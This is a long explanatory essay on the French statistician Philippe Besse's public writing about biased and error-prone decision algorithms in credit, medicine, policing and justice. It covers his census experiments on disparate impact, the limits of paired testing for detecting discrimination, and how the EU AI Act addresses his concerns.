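# Philippe Besse's public writing on algorithms and AI in The Conversation France and the French press

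## From statistics to the French debate on algorithms, 2017 to 2020

Philippe Besse is a French statistician, emeritus professor at INSA Toulouse, an engineering school, and a member of the Toulouse Mathematics Institute. He has also worked with OBVIA, an observatory at Université Laval in Quebec that studies the social effects of AI. His articles for general readers are about software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or early release from prison. They appeared in 2021 in The Conversation France, where academics write for the public, and in 2023 and 2024 in the weekly Le Point and the daily La Croix. Much of their argument comes from work he did with a lawyer and two fellow statisticians between 2017 and 2020.

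Besse limited his subject early to everyday decisions about people. In the slides of *Éthique & IA au quotidien*, he, Castets Renard and colleagues excluded science fiction (transhumanism, the technological singularity) and the sociology of lost jobs and Big Brother. The systems that interested him rely on supervised learning, which means fitting a rule to past cases with known outcomes and using it to predict new ones.

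A credit score shows how it works. A bank has files on some thousands of former borrowers. Each file gives the borrower's income, age, occupation and so on, and records whether the borrower repaid. A program looks for the rule that best separates those who repaid from those who defaulted. In the simplest case the rule is a weighted sum:

score = w0 + w1 × income + w2 × age + …

The program adjusts the weights until the rule makes as few mistakes as possible on the old files. The bank then tests the rule on files it had kept aside, since a rule can fit its training data almost perfectly and still predict badly elsewhere. Finally, the bank scores each new applicant and lends to those above a threshold. The rule comes from the lending record, not from anyone at the bank writing down what makes a good borrower, so it also carries over any systemic bias, meaning inequality already present in the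 data.

### The CNIL debate and the article of 2018

The Digital Republic Act of October 2016 tasked France's data protection authority, the CNIL, with organising a public discussion of digital ethics. The CNIL chose algorithms as the theme and opened the debate on 23 January 2017, with seventeen partner organisations already involved. The CNIL's record of the day, *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics* (2017), includes a survey by the polling firm IFOP. Eight in ten French people had heard of algorithms, but only a third knew precisely what they were. Asked to choose, 53% called them a source of errors and 47% reliable.

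That afternoon, Claude Kirchner of Inria, the national computer science institute, warned the panel not to let machine learning take over the discussion, which went against the approach Besse would take. Admission Post-Bac, the program that then assigned school leavers to universities, did not learn from data. It followed fixed rules, and one could prove that such rules did what their designers intended. Besse was concerned with rules learned from data rather than written by a designer, for which there is no such proof, only an estimated error rate.

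Besse, the Toulouse law professor Céline Castets-Renard and the statistician Aurélien Garivier sent the CNIL a contribution titled *Loyauté des décisions algorithmiques* ("The fairness of algorithmic decisions"). Besse (2017) gave a talk with the same title to his own institute on 4 May 2017. The statistician Jean-Michel Loubes then joined them to turn one section of the contribution into an article. Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues (2018) posted a first version, *L'IA du Quotidien peut elle être Éthique* ("Can everyday AI be ethical?"), in October 2018. The final text, *L'IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique* (2018), came out in December in *Statistique et société*, a journal of the French Statistical Society. Garivier (2020) was still lecturing from the article two years later, in *Loyauté des décisions algorithmiques*.

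The article approaches AI from the history of statistics. From the 1930s, after the work of Ronald Fisher, statisticians built models mainly to explain, for instance to establish whether a drug works or a fertiliser raises the yield, and they used formal tests to control the risk of a wrong answer. Since the late 1990s researchers have produced many methods, including random forests and neural networks, whose only purpose is to predict well. Besse and colleagues saw a drawback in this. A scientist can test a theory and reject it, whereas a learned rule preserves the state of the world in its training sample and then helps to reproduce it. They again used credit as an example. If a bank overestimates an applicant's risk, it charges a higher rate, which raises the repayments and makes default more likely.

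### What the law covered, risk by risk

The article sorts the dangers by how the law already addressed them. Privacy was the best covered. Under the GDPR, the European data protection regulation that took effect in May 2018, a company must be able to show that it controls the personal data it handles, and risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article therefore leaves privacy aside, along with harm to competition, such as from automatic pricing.

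They found no rule on error. Neither French law nor the GDPR, they wrote, mentioned the quality of an automatic decision. An error rate of 30% is harmless when Netflix predicts a customer's taste in films but serious when a judge is assessing a prisoner's risk of reoffending. They wanted the law to treat algorithms like opinion polls, whose publishers must state the margin of uncertainty. Their claim about the GDPR was a little too strong. Under Recital 71, those who profile people should minimise the risk of error, as Besse pointed out in the slides for a course he gave at INSA in 2020 and 2021, *Risques Éthiques & Juridiques des Impacts Sociétaux des Algorithmes d'IA*. But a recital guides the interpretation of a law and creates no duty of its own, so there was still no binding rule on error.

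Opacity was a more complicated problem. A rejected applicant can see what counted against her if the algorithm is a weighted sum, but not if it uses several hundred decision trees or a neural network with millions of parameters, where a high income may help or hurt depending on some other variable. Lawyers and engineers use the term explainability for the possibility of saying which factors led an algorithm to a given decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, national law authorises it or the person consents. Besse and colleagues thought these exceptions made the rule largely ineffective, since access to credit or housing nearly always involves a contract. The applicant can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result.

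France went further, though mainly for its own administration. Under a law of 20 June 2018, a public body that uses an algorithm to make a decision must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it handled their case. The Constitutional Council added that no public body may base a decision solely on an algorithm that rewrites its own rules without supervision. Private firms only had to disclose the general rules of the processing on request, and could withhold trade secrets. Besse, Castets Renard and colleagues (2020) concluded in a January talk, *Implications Juridiques & Éthique des Algorithmes d'IA*, that these rules served more to identify a responsible human than to secure an explanation.

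The French penal code provides for up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000 for refusing someone a job or a service because of sex, origin or any of some twenty other sensitive attributes. In October 2018 the four authors mistakenly wrote that French law dealt only with discrimination against individuals. They corrected this in December by citing a law of 27 May 2008 on indirect discrimination. It covers any apparently neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the criterion and the means are necessary and appropriate. It can therefore apply to a credit rule that never mentions sex. Part of their complaint still stood, because the 2008 law contains no measure of disadvantage, French courts had not adopted one and, by the authors' account, victims had to prove their case.

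In France, the usual way to prove discrimination is paired testing, in which someone sends two applications that differ only in a sensitive attribute and compares how they are treated. The courts have accepted such evidence since a 2002 ruling. Besse and his co-authors proposed a version for algorithms, in which the tester takes a sample of files, switches the sex in each one and runs the program again. Anyone whose result changes has a grievance, even if only a handful of people are affected. But the test works only if the program uses the applicant's recorded sex. Shopping habits, location data or opinions on social networks can reveal it indirectly, and a program that relies on those will pass the test even if it grants few women loans, because switching the recorded sex changes none of its results.

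### Three levels of bias

Detecting that kind of discrimination requires comparing groups. One public software library that Besse showed his students offers seventy indicators for doing so, and the law gives no reason to prefer any of them. In his course, Besse reduced the choice to three levels. Here S = 0 denotes the protected group and S = 1 the other, Y = 1 denotes people who are in fact creditworthy, and Ŷ = 1 denotes those who get the loan.

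The first level is disparate impact, the rate of favourable decisions in the protected group divided by the rate in the other group:

DI = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

The second compares how often the algorithm is wrong about each group:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = 0) / P(Ŷ ≠ Y | S = 1)

Face recognition is the standard case, with error rates of around 30% for women of African descent and 1% for men of European descent, by the figures in the 2018 article. The third level separates the two kinds of mistake, because a loan wrongly granted and a loan wrongly refused do not hurt the same people:

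false positives: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 1)

false negatives: P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, S = 0) / P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, S = 1)

(Besse's slides have true positives in place of false negatives. The two rates add up to one within each group, so they carry the same information, although the ratios come out differently.)

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to the bank.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
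| Creditworthy | 40 | 50 |
| Loans granted | 30 | 50 |
| of which to creditworthy applicants | 28 | 45 |
| of which to others | 2 | 5 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 12 | 5 |

Disparate impact is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6. Under the 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The bank falls below that threshold, although an American employer can still defend itself by showing that its criteria serve a business need. The algorithm is wrong about 14 women and 10 men, so the error rates are 14% and 10% and their ratio is 1.4. The gap is widest at the third level, where the bank turns away 12 of the 40 creditworthy women (30%) and 5 of the 50 creditworthy men (10%). It also mistakenly lends to 10% of the men who are not creditworthy, compared with about 3% of such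 women.

The example also separates the bias in the data from the bias the algorithm adds. An algorithm that lent to every creditworthy applicant and nobody else would give 40 loans to women and 50 to men, a disparate impact of 0.8. The algorithm's mistakes lower the figure further, to 0.6. To raise it to 1, the bank would have to lend to at least ten women who are not creditworthy, refuse at least ten men who are, or do some of each. Besse warned his students that correcting one bias disturbs the others, and he called the right amount of positive discrimination a political question.

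With only two hundred applicants, the estimate of 0.6 is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.81, so a lawyer for the bank could argue that the true value might just clear the American threshold. Besse, Loubes and two co-authors had worked out intervals of this kind in 2018 to account for this uncertainty, and Besse later applied them to American census data.

### One applicable law or dozens of charters

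In 2018 the four authors wrote that it was too early for another law, because research on the subject was two or three years old and the latest French statute had only just come into force. The one possible exception was a requirement that firms display an error rate. In the meantime they were well disposed towards professional codes, a Hippocratic oath for data scientists and labels that an outside auditor would award.

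By January 2020 Besse had changed his emphasis. A heading in his talk that month at Tournefeuille, near Toulouse, advises trusting the law rather than ethics. In the INSA course he put it this way: "Une loi applicable est préférable à des dizaines de chartes éthiques" (one applicable law is preferable to dozens of ethics charters). He asked, with some irony, whether companies were philanthropic and altruistic, and warned of "ethical washing". He also gave his students a French example, a 2018 study of software that sorts job candidates using transcripts of their video interviews. The study reported a score of 0.69, where chance would give 0.5. Besse noted that it did not mention possible bias.

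The important word in the maxim is "applicable". French law already made discrimination punishable by prison, but Besse thought France had no practical means of applying that law to an algorithm, which would require auditable systems, a way to detect violations and perhaps a reversal of the burden of proof.

In March 2020 the Institut Montaigne, a privately funded think tank close to business and the senior civil service, reached a different conclusion. Its report *Algorithmes : contrôle des biais S.V.P* opposed both a general law on algorithmic bias and systematic checks by the state. The institute argued that France already had plenty of anti-discrimination law, which also applied to software. There was still little experience to draw on, and a special law might block innovation without addressing the underlying problem. Systematic checks were impractical because experience with the GDPR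 had shown that no authority could inspect every use of personal data in advance. The institute also noted, as Besse's work tends not to, that humans discriminate too, and inconsistently, whereas an algorithm at least applies one rule whose results can be measured.

The two sides were close on technique. The Institut Montaigne wanted developers to test algorithms for bias as drug makers test for side effects. It would let them use sensitive attributes in these tests under strict conditions, because nobody can find a bias against women in data that doesn't record sex. For systems that govern access to a job or a bank account, it recommended openness about data and goals, a right of appeal, and audits by a third party or the state. Besse had taken roughly the same position on most of these points in 2018.

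The institute's argument from experience is weaker than it looks, because the small number of public cases of algorithmic discrimination in France is also what one would expect if victims have no way of detecting it. The impossibility of inspecting everything in advance doesn't answer the request for a legal measure and a workable means of proof. Even the report's table of contents describes applying existing law to algorithms as "imparfaite et difficile" (imperfect and difficult). A bank that followed the report's advice in 2020 would have run the test and found its 0.6, but neither the bank nor a French judge would have had a rule for deciding whether 0.6 was too low.

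## The 2021 article in The Conversation on medicine, police and justice

On 1 December 2021 The Conversation France published Besse's article "Médecine, police, justice : l'intelligence artificielle a de réelles limites" (medicine, police, justice: artificial intelligence has real limits). Besse summarised its thesis in *Conformité Européenne des Systèmes d'IA*, a later paper for statisticians, where he wrote that media hype makes people greatly overrate what AI can do. He added that performance drops further when AI has to predict what one person will do, for instance whether someone will buy, leave, turn violent or fall ill. He did not record in that paper or his other academic work which cases the article used or how he ordered its argument. But he wrote about all three fields for colleagues between 2020 and 2022, and those papers contain the reasoning behind the title. The article is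 the only one of his pieces in The Conversation that he lists in those papers.

The Conversation France is the French edition of a network that began in Australia. Academics write the articles and approve the final text after journalists edit it. The Conversation France's *Rapport d'impact 2025* (2025) reports that 15,500 academics had written for the site, which had published 24,500 articles since 2015 and had 17 journalists on staff. Dues from member institutions provide 60% of its funding, gifts and sponsorship 24% and public subsidies 11%. The editors make specialists' writing readable but do not referee the research, so the reliability of Besse's claims depends on the work behind them.

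### The health article of 2020

Much of that work is in an article on AI in health by Besse, Besse-Patin and Castets-Renard, *Implications juridiques et éthiques des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle* (*Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Health Field*), which the journal *Statistique et Société* published in December 2020. The article begins with the public hype since 2012 about AI's successes in image recognition, translation and the game of go. Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had good reason to promote these successes, because they make their money by applying the same technology to advertising. However, a patient can learn little about how well AI works in one field from its success in another.

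Besse and colleagues distinguished two ways of building a medical program. In the first, used in the 1970s and 1980s, engineers wrote down the rules that specialists followed. MYCIN used such rules to choose an antibiotic. The second is supervised learning, which they called "empirical AI". It learns from past cases and can only be as good as those cases.

They therefore recommend that researchers correct biases in their data, estimate their errors rigorously and submit their code with their papers so that others can reproduce the results. Health authorities should look for bias before they certify a device, keep checking its quality afterwards, and be able to say who is responsible at each stage, from collecting the data to using the program. Patients should be told what part an algorithm played in their care and how often it is wrong.

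The authors also ranked medical problems by what they expected the data to yield. They would let researchers use national health records without asking each patient for work on medical imaging and on rare or single-gene diseases. They would not open genomic data for work on diseases with many causes, because someone might identify the patients and the science did not yet justify that risk.

Besse wanted doctors to tell patients the risk of error, partly as a substitute for explaining the decision. He pointed out that an algorithm is often opaque because what it models is complicated, and that a simpler one may harm the patient by being less accurate. When a diagnosis depends on too many factors for anyone to explain, precise information about the risk of error would still let the patient give informed consent. This is sensible, but the error rate has to be the one for the patient's own group.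 A rate of 5% over all patients can hide a rate of 15% in a group that was scarce in the training data, and a patient from that group who is told 5% has not given informed consent.

### Why a good test score can mislead

Developers usually pick their test cases at random from the same files as the training data, a practice Besse considered far too common in academic research. These test cases come from the same machines and operators as the training data and have been cleaned in the same way, whereas data in daily use have gaps and faults. Besse wanted developers to test on data as they will arrive in practice, and to build in a check that stops the program from judging cases unlike any it was trained on.

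Besse cited a 2021 review by Roberts and colleagues, which examined 62 studies of programs meant to detect Covid-19 in chest images and found none of the programs fit for clinical use. Some developers had taken their Covid images from adults and their healthy images from small children. A program can score very well on such a collection by telling adults from children.

The same problem had appeared in hospitals. In June 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a widely sold American program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, had reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. In Michigan it scored 0.63. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

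When an event is rare, even a fairly accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct predictions. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 will commit a violent act, and a program identifies 80% of them and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. It will flag 80 people correctly and 990 wrongly.

| | Will be violent | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program raises an alarm | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
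| Program raises none | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms are right, or about 7%. The program is right for about 90% of the people, but one that never raised an alarm would be right for about 99%. Besse therefore insisted that developers justify their choice of measure for each use and give more weight to whichever mistake does more harm.

Human behaviour brings a further difficulty, and this one is at the centre of his argument. His slides write the outcome Y as a function of the recorded variables X plus a remainder:

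Y = f(X) + ε

The program estimates f from past cases and obtains f̂. Its average squared error on new cases then has two parts:

E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = Var(ε) + E[(f(X) − f̂(X))²]

More data and better methods reduce the second part but not the first, which comes from factors missing from the files, such as a quarrel, a new friend or a job offer. Engineers in a factory know most of the relevant factors and can measure them, but nobody has a comparable list of what will affect a prisoner over the next two years.

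The second part is also hard to reduce when there are many variables. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person can combine in more than a million ways, so a file of 100,000 people leaves most combinations empty. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Besse described the history of statistics as a series of methods for coping with it, from dropping variables to limiting the size of a decision tree. These methods stop a program from treating chance patterns as real ones, but they cannot supply unrecorded information.

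Finally, people help produce the outcomes that a program learns from. If two districts each have 100 drug offences but the police patrol one more heavily, they might record 20 offences there and 10 in the other. A program trained on these records will rate the heavily patrolled district twice as dangerous, and it will score very well in tests because the test data come from the same patrols. Courts find out whether prisoners reoffend only if they release them, so their records lack outcomes for those they keep in prison. In medicine, a doctor who acts on a correct warning may prevent the illness and so make the warning look false.

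### From the article to a ministry conference

Besse (2022) presented *Risques discriminatoires des algorithmes impliqués dans des systèmes d'IA* on 4 October 2022 at a conference on platform work and social protection, held by the statistics directorate of France's social affairs ministries. His slides listed the main risks of AI and what existing law provided for each. For the risk of error, he cited his Conversation article and wrote "néant" (nothing) for the law. The slides show that he brought an argument written for the general public to a social policy audience, but not whether any official acted on it.

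"Nothing" was an overstatement for medicine, though it was much closer to the truth for police and courts. Since May 2021 a European regulation has required makers of medical devices, including software, to show that their products perform as intended. In *Statistique & Règlement Européen des Systèmes d'IA (AI Act)*, a working paper dated the day after the Conversation article, Besse (2021) himself noted that the American FDA and the French Haute Autorité de Santé were already asking for evidence about devices that contain a learning algorithm.

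He expected the AI Act, then a draft, to close the gap, because Article 15 would require suppliers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems were. But he warned readers to study the list of high-risk systems closely. The draft covered scores that estimate whether a person will offend or reoffend. It did not explicitly cover programs that rate places, such as the American PredPol or PAVED, which the French gendarmerie uses to anticipate burglaries. It covered tools for judges, such as the justice ministry's DataJust project, but not tools that law firms use to forecast judgments. By the time of his later paper, the ministry had abandoned DataJust.

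### Predicting how lives turn out

The best direct test of Besse's claim about behaviour had come out the year before his article. Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 on the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict the lives of American children. The researchers had followed the families since the children's birth around 2000 and gave the teams data up to age nine, with nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers held back part of the answers and scored every entry on them:

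R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors when one predicts the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They barely beat a simple regression on four variables the organisers had picked beforehand.

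The result may reflect the size of the file more than the nature of human lives, since 4,242 families are very few for 13,000 variables. Later work partly supports this objection. In 2023 Savcisens and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on Denmark's national registers of jobs, incomes and health, and it predicted early death better than the older methods they compared it with. But death depends on health and age in a way that eviction doesn't. In 2024 Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the American families at length. They traced part of the failure to the limited sample and part to influences that the survey had measured badly or not at all. A bigger sample would help only with the first. The limit Besse described has shifted a little where states keep very complete records, but it still holds for ordinary life events.

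### Breast screening in Sweden

Medicine has moved much further. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening in 2021 and 2022 to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

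| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues reported the two-year follow-up in 2026. Radiologists had 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly rose, from 1.4% of women to 1.5%. The cancers that surfaced between screenings matter most, because they include the ones that screening missed. Their number fell from 93 to 82. That drop could be chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI group would do no worse, and it did show this.

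The trial did not measure deaths, and some of the additional cancers might never have harmed anyone. It also used only one program, with fairly experienced radiologists. Even so, it meets nearly every demand that Besse made in 2020 and 2021. The researchers tested the program on women who came for screening, left the decisions to radiologists, and waited two years to see what had been missed. Mammograms are also a favourable case by his own reasoning, since the tumour is either in the breast or not and the image shows much of what the program needs. If the title of his article meant that AI would not improve medical diagnosis, it was wrong by 2026. The sepsis alarm supports his warning about programs that nobody has tested in use, which still stands.

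### Cameras, patrols and reoffending

A law of May 2023 allowed French police and transport operators to try out software that scans camera footage for eight kinds of event, in preparation for the Paris Olympics. An official evaluation committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of the Conseil d'État, reported on the trial in January 2025. The software did fairly well at spotting people who entered forbidden areas, but had trouble counting people in dense crowds. Its results varied widely with the operator, the place and the position of the cameras. At the national railway company, it raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which some 62% were false and only 21 (about 8%) were useful to staff.

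This was image recognition, the technique that did so well in Swedish clinics. The difference in results comes largely from the conditions. A clinic takes every mammogram in the same position with the same kind of machine, while a station camera films crowds and thousands of harmless bags in changing light.

Forecasting crime is harder still. In 2023 The Markup, an American news site, checked 23,631 forecasts that PredPol's maker produced for the police of Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type later reported in the area, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was probably not low because patrols had scared offenders away, since a Plainfield police captain said his officers had rarely used the forecasts, if at all.

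The most telling comparison for the courts comes from a 2018 study in which Dressel and Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, on defendants from Florida. It was right about 65% of the time. A formula using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions, which a judge can find on the first page of the file, was just as accurate.

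## Whether the AI Act can expose a discriminatory algorithm, 2021 to 2026

Besse argued in 2018 that paired testing could miss a discriminatory algorithm. He then tried paired testing on real data, and the results largely explain what he wanted from the AI Act.

### The census experiments

*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) uses the Adult dataset, which covers about 48,000 people from the 1994 American census. Researchers often use it to compare methods for studying algorithmic bias. The task is to use facts such as age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The team treated high income as a stand-in for creditworthiness. This is crude, but the dataset gives everyone's true income level, whereas a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lent to.

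Women in the file had high incomes 0.36 times as often as men. The team trained a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into a probability), a decision tree, a neural network and a method that adds up many small trees, and all four widened the gap. Only about 24% of the people in the file had high incomes, and the models tended to miss them, especially the women.

Training on equal numbers of women and men hardly changed the gap in favourable predictions, and neither did deleting sex from the data. Using separate models for women and men narrowed it somewhat. Lowering the threshold for women until their rate of favourable predictions reached about four fifths of men's did work. However, if 31.5% of men get a favourable decision, which is the share of men with high incomes, then about 25% of women must get one too. Fewer than 12% of the women have high incomes, so more than half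 of the favourable decisions for women would be wrong.

*European Compliance of AI Systems* (Besse, 2022), the paper for statisticians that also summarizes his Conversation article, repeats the exercise with 45,000 people from the same file. By Besse's figures, disparate impact in the data was 0.38. A logistic regression classified about 84% of people correctly and lowered disparate impact to 0.25, a drop too large to attribute to chance. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified about 86% correctly, and its disparate impact of 0.36 was close to that of the data. Because a random forest is opaque, Besse also pruned a single tree from about a hundred end points to about ten to make it readable. The pruned tree was no more accurate than the regression.

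### Why deleting sex changes so little

When Besse removed sex from the logistic regression, disparate impact went from 0.25 to 0.27. To see why it moved so little, take a linear score with only two variables, weekly hours and sex (S = 1 for men):

score = a + b × hours + c × S

Men in the file work longer hours on average, so hours partly predict sex:

S = d + g × hours + u

Here u is the part of S that hours cannot predict. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

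score = (a + cd) + (b + cg) × hours + cu

If the bank deletes sex and fits the rule again, the weight on hours changes from b to b + cg, which includes part of the effect of sex. Deleting sex removes only cu. Adding occupation, marital status and children makes u smaller, because together they predict sex better than hours do. The algebra is exact only for ordinary linear regression, but logistic regression behaves much the same way, and more flexible methods can reconstruct sex from combinations of variables.

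Paired testing, which switches the sex in a file and checks whether the decision changes, finds nothing when the algorithm doesn't use sex. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who works at least 40 hours a week, and 80 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women do. The disparate impact, which is the women's approval rate divided by the men's, is 0.375, yet switching the sex in all 200 files would not change a single decision. If the bank's rule does include sex, the test detects only its direct effect and misses any effect that comes through working hours. In Besse's example, switching the sex gave a ratio of 0.90, above the American threshold of 0.8, although the women in his sample received favourable predictions about a quarter as often as the men.

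Besse and colleagues pointed out that a firm could also cheat by running each applicant through the program twice, once as a woman and once as a man, and keeping the better result. The program would then pass every paired test, because switching an applicant's sex would not change the result. When they tried this on the census data, disparate impact barely changed.

Under the 2008 law on indirect discrimination, the bank must be able to justify relying on working hours, even if it treats people with the same hours alike. But the test finds no difference between such people, so a tester has no reason to ask for that justification. Besse concluded that proving discrimination from outside was "mission impossible" for an affected person, and that only an audit of honest documentation, covering the data, the training and the results, could determine whether it had occurred.

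### A compromise for the bank

Besse's small tree made these mistakes:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High incomes in the data | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Low earners predicted high (false positives) | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| High earners predicted low (false negatives) | 41% | 38% |
| All errors | about 6% | 17% |

(Besse gives 7.9% for all errors among women, but his other figures imply about 6%.)

Besse concluded from the false positives that the tree favoured men, although the last row suggests that it treats women better. A man with a low income was five times as likely as a woman with a low income to get a loan by mistake, so the bank was taking risks on men that it would not take on women. He therefore trained a separate tree for each sex and lowered the threshold for women from 0.5 to 0.2 to bring the two false positive rates closer. This reduced all three levels of bias. The bank would lose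 some accuracy and lend to more women who might not repay, but it could explain its decisions. Besse called this the least bad solution and wanted firms to set out such choices in their documentation.

Besse was partly answering Goglin, who had argued in The Conversation France in September 2021 that correcting systemic bias in credit scores would push women into excessive debt. Besse thought this argument somewhat paternalistic, since nobody was worrying about the men who got loans by mistake.

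His reading of the false positives is open to question, though. A bank that applies the same threshold to everyone will usually make fewer false positives in the group with fewer high earners, because fewer of its members come near the threshold, so the difference doesn't mean the bank has a laxer standard for men. Besse's correction would create a laxer standard for women, with the bank lending to a woman with an estimated 25% chance of a high income and refusing a man with 45%.

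This may also break the French ban on refusing someone a service because of their sex. In 2011, the EU Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers use sex to set premiums. A paired test, which does not detect the biased regression, could easily detect Besse's correction.

### Besse's objections to the draft

Besse's main criticism of the draft AI Act, in his October 2022 talk at the social affairs ministries, was that it protected the buyer of a system and not the person affected. A bank that bought a credit-scoring system would learn how accurate it was and for which groups it worked badly, but a loan applicant would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and on whatever the bank chose to explain.

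He also objected to the conformity assessment. An outside body would examine AI in products that already needed certification, such as medical devices, but the makers of hiring and credit systems would certify their own. Oddly, Besse noted, a lift with rudimentary logic would face a stricter check than software that affects access to jobs or justice. Although the draft required makers to look for bias in their data, it did not specify how to measure that bias or whether to correct it. He also asked who would be allowed to read the documentation and logs, and whether they would have the skills to understand them.

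In May 2024 Besse went further in *Intelligence artificielle*, an opinion piece in La Croix written with Besnier and Duquesne. They wrote that the regulation provided for no conformity check before deployment in areas such as health, employment, justice and credit. They expected it to work well only for AI inside products already subject to inspection.

### What the adopted Act changed

The charge in La Croix is wrong as it stands. Article 43 of the Act adopted in 2024 requires every high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale or into use. But for hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and justice, the maker carries out the assessment alone, and only some biometric systems may need an outside body to do it. If the three authors meant that nobody independent checks these systems beforehand, they were right, and Besse had said so more carefully in 2022.

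In the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers say they limited outside checks "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers know product safety but have limited experience with AI. That worry is reasonable, since an auditor who knows how to test a lift may not know how to judge a disparate impact of 0.25, especially when no rule sets a limit. But it is a reason to train auditors. The makers who now assess their own systems have no set limit to apply either, and they have a reason to judge those systems leniently.

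On correcting bias, Besse got much of what he asked for. Article 10 of the adopted text requires makers to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The draft had stopped at examining the data for it. The 2024 text also allowed makers to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health for this purpose, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. (Sex is not on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, so a bank could already record it for testing.)

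The Act still contains no measure of bias and no threshold. Article 10 concerns data, but in Besse's experiment the logistic regression added to the bias already in the data, lowering the ratio from 0.38 to 0.25. A maker that examined only the data would miss this added bias. The general duty in Article 9 to manage risks to fundamental rights should cover it, but leaves the maker to decide what is acceptable.

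The final Act gave people affected by AI systems rights that the draft did not contain. An organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about people must tell them so. Under Article 86, anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A woman refused a loan could learn that her working hours counted against her, but not that the bank refuses women far more often than men, because showing that requires every applicant's results.

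Article 27 comes closer to addressing effects on the group as a whole. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scores or for life and health insurance to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify which groups the system may affect and how it may harm them, and send the results to the supervisory authority. An ordinary private employer that sorts job applications by algorithm has no such duty, although hiring is one of Besse's main examples.

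Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation they need for their work, which is the best answer to Besse's question about who may read it. In France those bodies would include the Défenseur des droits, the public defender of rights, who handles discrimination complaints. If the documentation does not show whether a system discriminates, such a body can ask the supervisory authority to organise a technical test. An expert could then run the system on thousands of files and compare the results for women and men, which is what Besse's experiments call for. The affected person and her lawyer have no such access. They can complain to an authority, but it may lack the staff or the interest to pursue the case.

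Most of this has not started yet. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Besse wrote in 2022 that the draft might take three or four years to mature, as the GDPR had. A refused borrower will have no enforceable duty to rely on until more than six years after the draft.

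### The family benefits score

A French dispute over checks on welfare recipients illustrates how these provisions might work. Besse's questions apply directly to it, though his papers on the Act do not use it as an example. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) heads the network of offices that pay family, housing and income benefits to 13.8 million households a month. Its inspectors use a risk score to help choose which households to check for overpayments.

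The agency released the source code of its current model on 15 January 2026. It had previously refused to do this for a model in use. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains how the model works. CNAF staff checked 12,000 files selected at random and found that in 18% of them the household had received at least €600 too much over at least six months. A logistic regression estimates how likely other households are to have been overpaid to this extent. Because the files were a random sample, the model does not repeat the habits of earlier inspectors, in the way that a crime forecast trained on patrol records would repeat the habits of police patrols.

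CNAF left out sex, nationality, address and data on how people use its website, but kept income, benefits and changes in family circumstances. In the part of the model covering the period before income declarations were pre-filled, declaring child support multiplies the odds of a large overpayment by 1.9. For a household at the average risk of 18%, that would raise the estimate to about 29%. Most parents who receive child support are mothers, so this kind of variable can bring sex back into the score, just as hours did in the census data. Whether women get higher scores overall depends on all the variables together.

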